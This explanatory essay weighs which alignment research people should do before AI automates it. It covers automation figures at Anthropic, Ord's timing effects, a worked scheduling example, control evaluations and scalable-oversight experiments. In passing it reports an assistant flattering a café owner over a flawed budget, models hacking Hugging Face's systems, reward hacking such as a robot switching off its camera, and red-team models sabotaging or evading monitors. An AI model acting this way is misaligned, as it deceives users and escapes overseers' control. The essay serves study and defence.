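# Choosing alignment research worth doing before AI automates research

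## Alignment research, its automation so far, and the choice this creates

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents. People do this work at AI companies, government institutes, universities and small non-profit organisations. Until recently they did nearly all of it by hand. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and in some projects they also choose what to try next. Researchers and their funders therefore have to decide which work people should do now and which they should leave for AI systems that may soon do it faster and more cheaply.

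### What alignment researchers do

Suppose a company sells an assistant that advises small business owners. The company trained it partly on the choices of people who were shown pairs of answers and picked the one they liked better. A café owner pastes in a yearly budget for a second shop and asks for an opinion. The budget includes only six months of rent, but the assistant calls the plan exciting and does not mention the error. The company wanted honest advice, but the raters preferred pleasant answers, so the assistant learned to give those.

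An alignment researcher investigating the café owner's complaint first has to find out whether the assistant was flattering the owner or is just bad at arithmetic. She writes a test with four hundred budgets, each containing one planted error, and a script that counts how often the assistant points the error out. She then looks for the cause, perhaps by training two small models, one with the ratings and one without. She tries a remedy and runs the test again, and the score rises from 30% to 85%. She still has to work out whether the assistant has become more honest in general, or has only learned that budgets with a certain look contain mistakes and will still flatter people about other things, such as their novels.

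Writing the script is a crisp task, while interpreting the 85% is a fuzzy one. The terms come from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines them as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria: people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement errs systematically, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that AI-produced research will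 contain errors of this kind that nobody detects.

Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it, and she cannot safely find out by letting it try. She instead uses stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models, and has to judge how far the results apply to the real situation. Some work that looks well defined also requires judgement. When an AI agent automatically searches for situations in which a model misbehaves, a person or an AI has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

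In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between three kinds of work. The first tries to raise a single number. The second resembles ordinary science, with hypotheses and experiments. The third is conceptual work, where neither experiments nor proofs settle much and people mostly have to think. He puts a good deal of alignment research in the second group and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a decent record of judging ordinary science. The café researcher's experiments belong in that group, but asking whether a far more capable assistant would learn to hide its flattery from her tests would be conceptual work.

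### What a project can leave behind

The flattery project runs for a year and ends. Six kinds of thing might outlast it.

| Kind | Meaning | In the flattery project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow technical result | A specific method or finding tied to one kind of model or one failure | A way of collecting ratings that cuts flattery in this company's current model |
| Shared problem framing | A statement of a problem, with its vocabulary and often a way to measure progress, that many researchers use | The contrast between advice that pleases and advice that helps, with a score for the gap |
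| Dataset | A collection of examples on which others can train or test models | The four hundred budgets, with a note on each planted error |
| Evaluation | A procedure that turns a model's behaviour into a score or a verdict | The budgets together with the script, the instructions for running it and a pass mark |
| Trained people | Researchers who can take on harder problems than before | Two graduates who learned to design tests that a model cannot easily game |
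| Institutional foothold | A standing role, right of access, policy or legal power that lets safety work affect decisions | A company rule that no assistant goes on sale until the testing team has approved it |

The boundaries between these kinds of work are loose, since a dataset with a scoring script is already most of an evaluation. They are kept apart here because they stop being useful for different reasons. The new way of collecting ratings loses its use if the company stops training on ratings. The budgets can test any model that can read, until models score so high that the test no longer separates good models from bad ones, which researchers call a saturated benchmark. The sales rule does not depend on the model, but a new chief executive could quickly scrap it.

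Adoption also helps in judging such leftovers. Here it means documented use of a piece of safety work in an AI developer's training, testing or release decisions, or in regulation. A paper with two thousand citations has no adoption in this sense if no developer or regulator has used it. Adoption doesn't guarantee benefit, because a company can adopt a bad test.

### How far automation has come by late 2026

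An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already used agents to try to raise a score on an alignment problem. However, the published figures on automation mostly cover AI research and development as a whole, and come largely from AI developers themselves.

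The most detailed measure is an index that Anthropic introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led (AL4) 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

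*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of Claude's involvement. Anthropic was therefore measuring its own work with its own model as the judge, which is a reason to treat the numbers with some caution. The jump also depends on where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls. If many tasks were just below it in the spring, a modest improvement in the model would have moved them all over it at once.

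OpenAI is also trying to automate research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, in an early September update on this work, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems.

A share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research is moving. The first estimates of that came from system cards, the documents a developer publishes alongside a new model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times as fast, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

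An outside estimate followed on 5 November from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. METR had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main numbers. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026 at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. If that share is right, AI use accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain, which would by itself speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

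METR made its own judgement, but its estimate depends on evidence from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. But further automation could make the figure too low within months. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*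 (2026), he defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap and promises Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave far higher numbers for themselves, guessing that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. Both numbers could still be roughly right, because they measure different things. A speed-up factor is how many times faster a task gets done with AI than by people alone. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Speeding up half the work 12 times makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster, and making that half instantaneous would only double the project's speed.

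Human attention seems to be the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises an Anthropic study in which AI agents' working hours passed those of the company's human staff in March 2026. But the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

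How much of this applies to alignment is harder to tell. In one week of July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so these shares do not measure the effort involved. The crisp parts of alignment research, such as code and experiments with a clear score, have probably sped up about as much as similar work elsewhere. The fuzzy parts have no comparable measurement, since METR's index excludes them by design.

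### The minimum viable product for alignment

Leike had proposed automation as a deliberate strategy four years earlier, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022) takes its title from the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to align more capable successors. He reasoned that humans might never solve the whole problem unaided, but may not need to. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so a researcher could ask a model for a hundred proposals and keep the best. A system that only does research also needs no access to the open internet and does not have to be aligned in every respect. Leike acknowledged that such a system could probably speed up AI research in general too, perhaps by more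 than it speeds up alignment research. He did not think this drawback was decisive, because he expected general AI research to be automated anyway.

Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" in a more demanding sense, which is the one that matters here. He means AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A developer could have an alignment MVP and still employ people to review its work. He argues for aiming at an alignment MVP on the grounds that it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the MVP, and would then have fast expert help with the remaining work.

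Nothing Anthropic or METR reported in the autumn of 2026 amounts to an alignment MVP. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. People still have some research time before an MVP arrives, if one does, and they have to decide how to use it. They could leave to AI whatever it will soon do easily, write down problems in a form that AI systems can work on, or learn to check what those systems produce. One reader, replying to Leike on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research oneself. The reader added that the two overlap, since working hard on alignment may be a very good way to learn how to automate it.

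### When labour is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out a general way of thinking about such choices long before AI could do research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked how the value of an hour of work against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) depends on when someone does it. He described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

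*Nearsightedness* is the effect that favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong risk, or the wrong part of the right one.

*Course setting* favours an early start because correcting an effort that is heading in the wrong direction is worth more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* does too, because lasting skills and influence that need little upkeep bring benefits in every remaining year. Ord includes education in this category, along with making an organisation less likely to collapse. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or by recruiting people who recruit others. He thought one early hour of movement building could yield a hundred later ones, though he warned that growing too fast might dilute a movement or break it. *Serial depth* is the need for some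 work to happen in sequence. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor before the ninth, and adding people may not shorten a long chain of research steps by much. Ord was least sure of this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while growth or course setting done immediately might be worth ten times as much. He also made room for some early research, either to find out whether a risk is credible or to win enough academic respect that others join in. A reply under the essay went further, arguing that a movement needs actual research to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

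In January 2026, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in this field write, brought back Ord's essay and asked whether the decade's resources had gone to the right places. One commenter answered that more should have gone to community growth and less to research. A handful of comments is poor evidence, but the question was a fair one to ask about Ord's advice.

His advice depended heavily on when he expected human-level AI. He used a survey of experts that gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he planned for 25 to 35 years. Growth now has much less time to compound. A programme that takes three years to train a researcher is of little use if AI does most of the research within two years, unless the trainee learned to direct and judge the AI. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because researchers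 can study flattery and cheating on tests in existing models, whereas in 2014 they would have had to imagine them.

Ord mentioned only in passing that people might later build tools that make the same work easier, but this reason for waiting has grown stronger. In 2026 the tool may do the work itself. This reason applies most to narrow technical results, such as the café researcher's new way of collecting ratings, which an AI agent might reproduce in an afternoon. It applies much less to the company's rule about releases, since Ord counted political and other influence among the general-purpose resources worth building early, and a rule of that kind took somebody months of meetings to win.

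## The case for postponing research that AI will soon do cheaply

If an AI agent will soon be able to reproduce a researcher's method in an afternoon, she has a reason to work on something else until then. The reason is strongest when AI will later cut the work from months to days, and when waiting does no harm because nobody needs the results to use the first AI researchers safely.

One safety researcher applied this argument to his own projects. He worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and on detecting when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal route. He thought that AI could partly take over much of this work, and that developers could quite plausibly use early AI systems safely for research without it. If both were true, he was doing the work too early.

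The argument for postponing research holds only if people can wait for the result and AI will make it easier to get. An AI agent might quickly write a test for sabotage by AI systems that do research, but people need that test before they trust those systems with anything important. People might do without the answer to an obscure theoretical question for years, but waiting saves no work if AI will not make the answer easier to find.

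The case for postponing is also stronger because safety may need a lot of labour. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a scenario in which huge numbers of very capable AI systems work on capabilities while only people work on safety. If safety then needs a lot of labour quickly, people would be too few and too slow to provide it. AI would have to do most of the work, and people's work would matter mainly where AI is weak.

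### What people would do instead

The researcher who worried about his timing named two kinds of work that he thought were better suited to the present. One is *safe-use work*, fairly well-understood techniques that help people safely use early AI systems that do research. His example was the control evaluation, as the non-profit Redwood Research describes it. The evaluators assume that a model is trying to get past its overseers. One team makes the model cheat or sabotage as cleverly as it can, and another team sets up monitors and checks to stop it. They then estimate how much harm a hostile model could do under those precautions. A developer can use this estimate without knowing whether its model is hostile.

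The other is *groundwork*, which AI will speed up little at first and which people will need to align later systems. The best groundwork would be hard to hand to AI safely but, once finished, would let AI do much more. In interpretability, for example, an AI agent asked to explain a model's behaviour could produce thousands of explanations, many of which would only sound right. People first have to decide what makes an explanation good. Causal scrubbing is one attempt at this. It takes an explanation's claim about which internal activity matters, replaces the rest with activity from other inputs, and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. Once people trust such a definition, AI agents can search for explanations and discard those that don't meet it. Some groundwork may even be necessary for ever automating the later work safely.

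*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* makes a similar distinction between pipeline automation, where AI carries out a process that people designed, and research automation, where AI also comes up with the ideas. Its author thought people could already automate many safety pipelines with direct benefits, but was much more sceptical that the models of the time could do the research. Much groundwork consists of designing these pipelines, which someone still has to do.

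A commenter on the forum essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* drew up a similar list of work to do before AI research takes off. It includes oversight methods that let people speed up research safely, and hard-to-automate problems that a few years of effort might make easy to automate. It also includes policy and very conceptual research, as work that AI will not speed up much. Policy belongs on the list because someone who postpones narrow technical work doesn't have to do other technical work instead.

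### Money can wait, but researchers' hours cannot

A funder who accepts this argument could save money now and spend it later. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for doing so in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times in value, and donors could spend the proceeds during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. AI workers would also remove the hiring difficulties that now make it hard for organisations to grow.

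Funders already have something to spend money on. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that they encourage safety projects that could each make good use of $100 million or more in computing power or model access. Its author, who works at the evaluation group Apollo Research, thinks monitoring and control are the most obvious candidates.

Others would spend much sooner. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund argues for 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund, which runs a grant-making programme, argues that new organisations need calendar time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors need practice. It also expects staff at AI companies to give a great deal of money later, so a dollar given now is a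 larger share of the total. Cook and Corlouer (2022) used a model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

The two sides disagree about how much to save, but both assume that saving is possible. A researcher can use this year's hours to build lasting skills, but she cannot save the hours themselves for 2028. Postponing a task means doing a different one first, so she has to decide what order to do them in.

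### An illustrative example

Suppose a researcher has two equally valuable tasks, A and B, each of which would take 1,000 hours by hand. She has 1,000 hours before AI can do research capably. After that, AI will make A 20 times as fast and B only twice as fast.

If she does A first, B remains for the late period and takes 1,000 / 2 = 500 hours. If she does B first, A remains and takes 1,000 / 20 = 50 hours. Suppose the late period contains only 400 hours before someone has to decide whether to release a much more powerful system. She would finish only four-fifths of B if she had started with A, but would finish both with 350 hours left if she had started with B.

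She may have the forecast backwards, so that AI speeds up B 20 times and A only twice. The figures then swap.

| Use of the 1,000 early hours | Late hours needed if the forecast is right | Late hours needed if it is backwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on A | 500 | 50 |
| All on B | 50 | 500 |
| 750 on B, 250 on A | 162.5 | 387.5 |

Let p be the probability that the forecast is right. Doing B first leaves an expected 50p + 500(1 − p) = 500 − 450p hours, and doing A first leaves 50 + 450p. B first is better whenever p is more than one half, so she only needs to be more likely right than wrong about which task AI will speed up more. At p = 0.7, doing B first leaves an expected 185 hours and doing A first leaves 365.

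The last row of the table matters if she cares more about finishing in time than about the expected number of hours. Splitting the early hours 750 to 250 takes more hours than doing B first when the forecast is right, but she finishes within 400 hours whether or not it is right. Any split that gives B between about 223 and 777 hours also lets her finish within 400 hours in both cases.

Africa's March forecast in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) looks much like A and B. He expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a benchmark on a new model or implementing a method from a paper, within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to roughly double the speed of turning vague worries into precise questions, with no great change for 18 months. An example of this work is defining deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share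 its developers' aims, precisely enough that a test could measure it. He therefore advised funders to shift their main funding from implementation to open-ended technical work and the framing of precise questions.

This is one person's forecast, and he called the quantitative evidence on framing questions thin. The rest of his evidence quickly went out of date. When he wrote, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). His tentative guess that well-defined theoretical work might be automated 6 to 12 months later than experimental work now looks too cautious. But mathematics problems with known answers are well-defined tasks, so the result is little evidence about his forecast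 for framing questions. The $100 million grant proposal also describes models as much weaker at conceptual reasoning than their coding ability would suggest.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. It counts only labour, but if A consists of training runs that occupy scarce chips for three months, the researcher still has to wait three months even if an AI agent writes all the code in a minute. It also treats A and B as independent. If B depends on what she learns from A, she has to do at least part of A first, however much AI speeds up either task. AI might speed up neither task, in which case she should have started with the more important one. She may also need far more than 50 hours to check the AI's work on A.

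Limits on running research in parallel could matter too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* distinguishes soft constraints, which would slow an intelligence explosion even after AI had taken over research and development, from hard ones, which would prevent it. It also lists effects that push the other way, such as AI systems acquiring good research judgement much faster than people do. Soft constraints would shrink the factor of 20 and so weaken the case for waiting.

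### Four questions for any investment

The argument can be turned into four questions, which apply to a dataset or a company policy as well as to a research project.

Africa lists five properties that affect whether AI will later be able to do a piece of research cheaply: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback comes, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields someone has to combine. These properties are easier to judge in hindsight. He reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge, went slowly even with strong teams and access to automation, because many of the obstacles were hard to foresee. Cheap automated research may also not be useful. A commenter on the grant proposal feared that automated projects would raise their scores without making anything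 safer. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people optimise for it. The proposal's author agreed that this could happen and suggested ending any programme in which it kept happening.

*Does it need calendar time?* This question covers what Ord called serial depth. *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years because their steps must be done in order. If such an AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer makes those four pieces impossible to finish, even if that research completes all of the other 900 person-years. According to the note, theoretical work is probably the most sequential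 and the study of current models' behaviour the least. An AI that thinks faster than people might shorten a 25-year piece that consists of thinking, but it cannot do much to shorten one that consists of waiting for a parliament to vote or for a regulator to come to trust a new institution. MacAskill had a similar worry about his own case for saving money, that learning to give well on a large scale may depend on real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up.

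*Do the first AI researchers depend on it?* If people need a method to use early AI researchers safely, they cannot wait for those researchers to produce it. The answer to this question can override the answer to the first. AI may soon write control evaluations very cheaply, but a developer needs a working one before it lets AI agents work on its own code. The developer might sensibly pay people to build a rough version now and let AI improve it later.

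Work finished early has to keep its value until someone uses it. In the example, suppose that A stays fresh but half of B goes out of date before the late period, and the researcher has to redo that half with AI's help. Doing B first then leaves 50 + 250 = 300 hours of work for the late period, still fewer than the 500 left by doing A first. Doing A first is better only if more than nine-tenths of B goes out of date. The rate at which early work goes out of date therefore matters less than the difference in speed-ups when that difference is large. It matters a great deal when AI will speed up both tasks by similar amounts, or when the early work covers only one model that its developer will soon replace.

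### Doubts about postponing

The researcher who worried about his timing also had doubts about postponing, partly because people rarely do good conceptual work in isolation from experiments. Someone who wants to define a good explanation has to have seen many bad ones, which she finds by running experiments, including some that AI could later run for her. He therefore thought some of this work was worth doing now, but in a different form and amount than if the experiments were the main product. A few small, rough experiments might be enough to show that a definition doesn't work, while a publishable study would take months. Someone replied that doing research by hand might also give people the experience they need to automate it. He agreed, but again thought the type and amount of work would differ.

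He also didn't trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate first, and he concluded that the mix of research should shift somewhat but perhaps not look extremely different from what people would choose if AI automation weren't coming. The example partly supports him. If the researcher cares only about expected hours, she should put everything into B even if her forecast is only slightly more likely than not to be right. When she has a deadline, a mix protects her against being wrong, though it adds 112.5 late hours if she is right.

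A deeper objection is that people may need to do research themselves in order to direct AI that does it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, whether people or AI do it. An hour of human research today then adds little, because AI will do most of the total. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as supervisors, and the amount of good research depends on AI's effort times people's ability to direct and judge it. If AI could produce 10,000 hours of research, a 10% improvement in its supervisors' judgement would add the equivalent of another 1,000 hours. The essay suggests, as a rough figure, that a unit of research experience gained today would be worth ten times as much once people are mainly supervising AI.

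A researcher who postpones A loses nothing in the additive model, but in the multiplicative model she may reach the late period unable to tell good work on A from bad.

Readers of the essay disagreed about which skills would matter. One argued that a researcher who wants AI to solve her favourite problem should work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided) instead of the problem itself. This reader thought that a lack of expert supervisors would not hold research back for long. Developers' inability to use their more powerful models safely would be a greater obstacle, and progress on oversight would help with everyone's problem at once. The reply was that nobody can measure whether two ways of using a model carry the same chance of catastrophe, and that measuring this would require the kind of fundamental research the reader wanted to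 postpone. The reader answered that a safety team would only need to be equally worried about both.

Another reader said he got useful answers from language models only when he almost knew the answer already, because otherwise he couldn't spot a convincing wrong one. That supports the multiplicative model, but it is one person's experience with the models of the time. Anthropic's agents spent most of their session time waiting for people, but that doesn't show whether those people needed deep knowledge of the subject or only had to click "approve".

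The multiplicative model changes the argument for postponing but doesn't overturn it. In the example, doing A first would break even only if what the researcher learned from it cut the 500 late hours on B to 50, and she would also have learned something by doing B. Spending 250 early hours on A to learn how to judge it is much easier to justify. The conclusion may also depend on the task, since a good test can check an AI agent's code, but the agent's interpretation of an experiment may fool anyone who has never interpreted one.

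The case for postponing assumes there will be a late period when people can use AI researchers and still have time to act on the results. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how to divide effort when nobody knows when a danger will arrive. He accepted that Ord's effects mostly favour growth and course setting early and direct research later, but argued that uncertain dates add reasons for direct research now. Only people working today can do anything about a danger that arrives soon, while many others will be able to work on one that arrives late. If extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, an hour of work therefore does more good on the danger that arrives soon.

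To put this into a formula, he assumed that when people are very unsure how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. One more unit of work then raises that chance in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total work the problem will have received by the time people need the solution. The value of that unit is proportional to p × n / r, where p is the probability that the problem arises in that form and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be.

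Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late-arrival problem would get 10 times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much when aimed at early arrival. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He was hesitant to take them at face value, and the estimates for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. The results also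 depended heavily on his assumption about diminishing returns.

The same formula, applied to tasks instead of dates, supports postponing A. In the 400 late hours, AI could help the researcher do the equivalent of 8,000 hours of work on A, but only 800 on B. An extra hour by hand today therefore adds proportionally much less to the total for A than for B.

Under the formula, the argument for postponing fails if developers use AI researchers almost entirely to improve capabilities, or if AI researchers arrive only shortly before AI systems that people cannot control. The late period would then contain few hours or none. AI would do little of either task, so people should have started with whichever mattered more, even if AI could have done it easily. A funder who thinks this outcome has a 20% chance should give it more than 20% of the weight when choosing projects, because less safety work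 will have been done in that case than in the others. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid preparing for early arrival because the effort will look wasted if AI comes later. Likewise, someone who spends 2027 doing by hand what an AI agent does in an afternoon in 2028 will look foolish, even if the choice was reasonable at the time.

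## The case for setting out problems that AI researchers can take up

A researcher who leaves a task to future AI systems still has to tell them what the task is. That is easy if she wants them to run a known test on a new model, but much harder if the task belongs to a line of theory that people have barely begun, because nobody can yet describe what progress on it would look like. Such theory seems a poor use of the next two years, because people won't finish it in time and it does little to make the first AI researchers safe to use.

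The 2025 forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that problems people would need decades to solve on their own are worth working on even if AI researchers arrive soon. Those AI researchers could take up any line of research that people can describe to them. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could go into their instructions, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Partial progress is useful because the better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI along it. The post's examples are agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, and decision theory, the study of rational choice.

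One reader thought the most valuable things to hand over were a way to check whether an approach works and early evidence about whether it can work at all. Another added that somebody has to choose to run the agents on the problem, and that this choice depends on who controls the computing power.

Some thought about a problem is almost certainly better than none, but how much better is disputed, and the post gives no example of an AI system continuing a half-finished line of work. Three older problem statements provide some evidence, because later researchers left a record of what they kept from each and what they dropped.

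### Problem statements that outlived their first methods

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted problems that people could run experiments on straight away. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful, unexpected results. It described five ways an office-cleaning robot could cause such an accident.

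| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The system satisfies the goal's wording but not its purpose | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Proper checking costs too much to do often | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
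| Safe exploration | The system tries something dangerous while learning | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions it did not train in | Use office habits on a factory floor |

They also suggested methods they called preliminary. For side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but a robot trained that way would also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, though standing still is a bad choice if the robot is carrying a heavy box. For scalable oversight, they proposed experiments in which a system learns to play Atari games but sees its true reward only occasionally, and has to work out the rest from the score on the screen.

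Other researchers soon took up the list. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied all five problems to programs that improve by variation and selection, and noted that experiments in that field often made side effects impossible by design, for example by using robots that could not damage anything. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) is one of several papers on the first problem, side effects, for which researchers had by then developed penalties and small test environments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 paper a landmark. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its categories, but also pointed to a later, broader survey that included monitoring and effects on society.

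Citations are weak evidence, since an author can cite a list without using it. Continued use of the terms is stronger evidence, and researchers studying today's language models still use two of the five. One is *reward hacking*. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on whether a model that reads about reward hacking becomes more likely to do it. The other, *scalable oversight*, has lasted partly because researchers were willing to change its meaning. In 2016 the difficulty was that checking is expensive. By 2022 it was that the person checking might know less than the system, and researchers had moved from the Atari experiments to methods such as debate between AI systems.

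The 2022 version came with a new kind of experiment, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier as a way to practise supervising systems that outperform their supervisors before any system outperforms everyone. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between the two groups. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, non-experts try to get good medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. The model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of nonsense.

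Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions on specialist subjects, and questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. They could talk to an AI assistant that was often wrong. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The experiment had only five people per task and 100 questions each. The researchers excluded one person from each group whose unaided score was too high for a non-expert.

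They also relaxed the original design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an existing answer key. Using an answer key made the experiment much cheaper, but it limits the test to questions that already have one, which are not the questions that worry people about future systems.

Sandwiching has lasted because researchers can use it to test different supervision methods. Bowman and colleagues tested plain conversation, which they expected to replace, and listed several candidates, including debate and AI-written critiques. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) stretched the idea to cover test sets labeled by language models instead of people.

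### Replacing the people with a score

Each round of a sandwiching experiment takes time because somebody has to recruit and pay participants. In a 2022 forum post, Bowman asked when researchers could do such tests without humans. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave one answer in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the future system being supervised.

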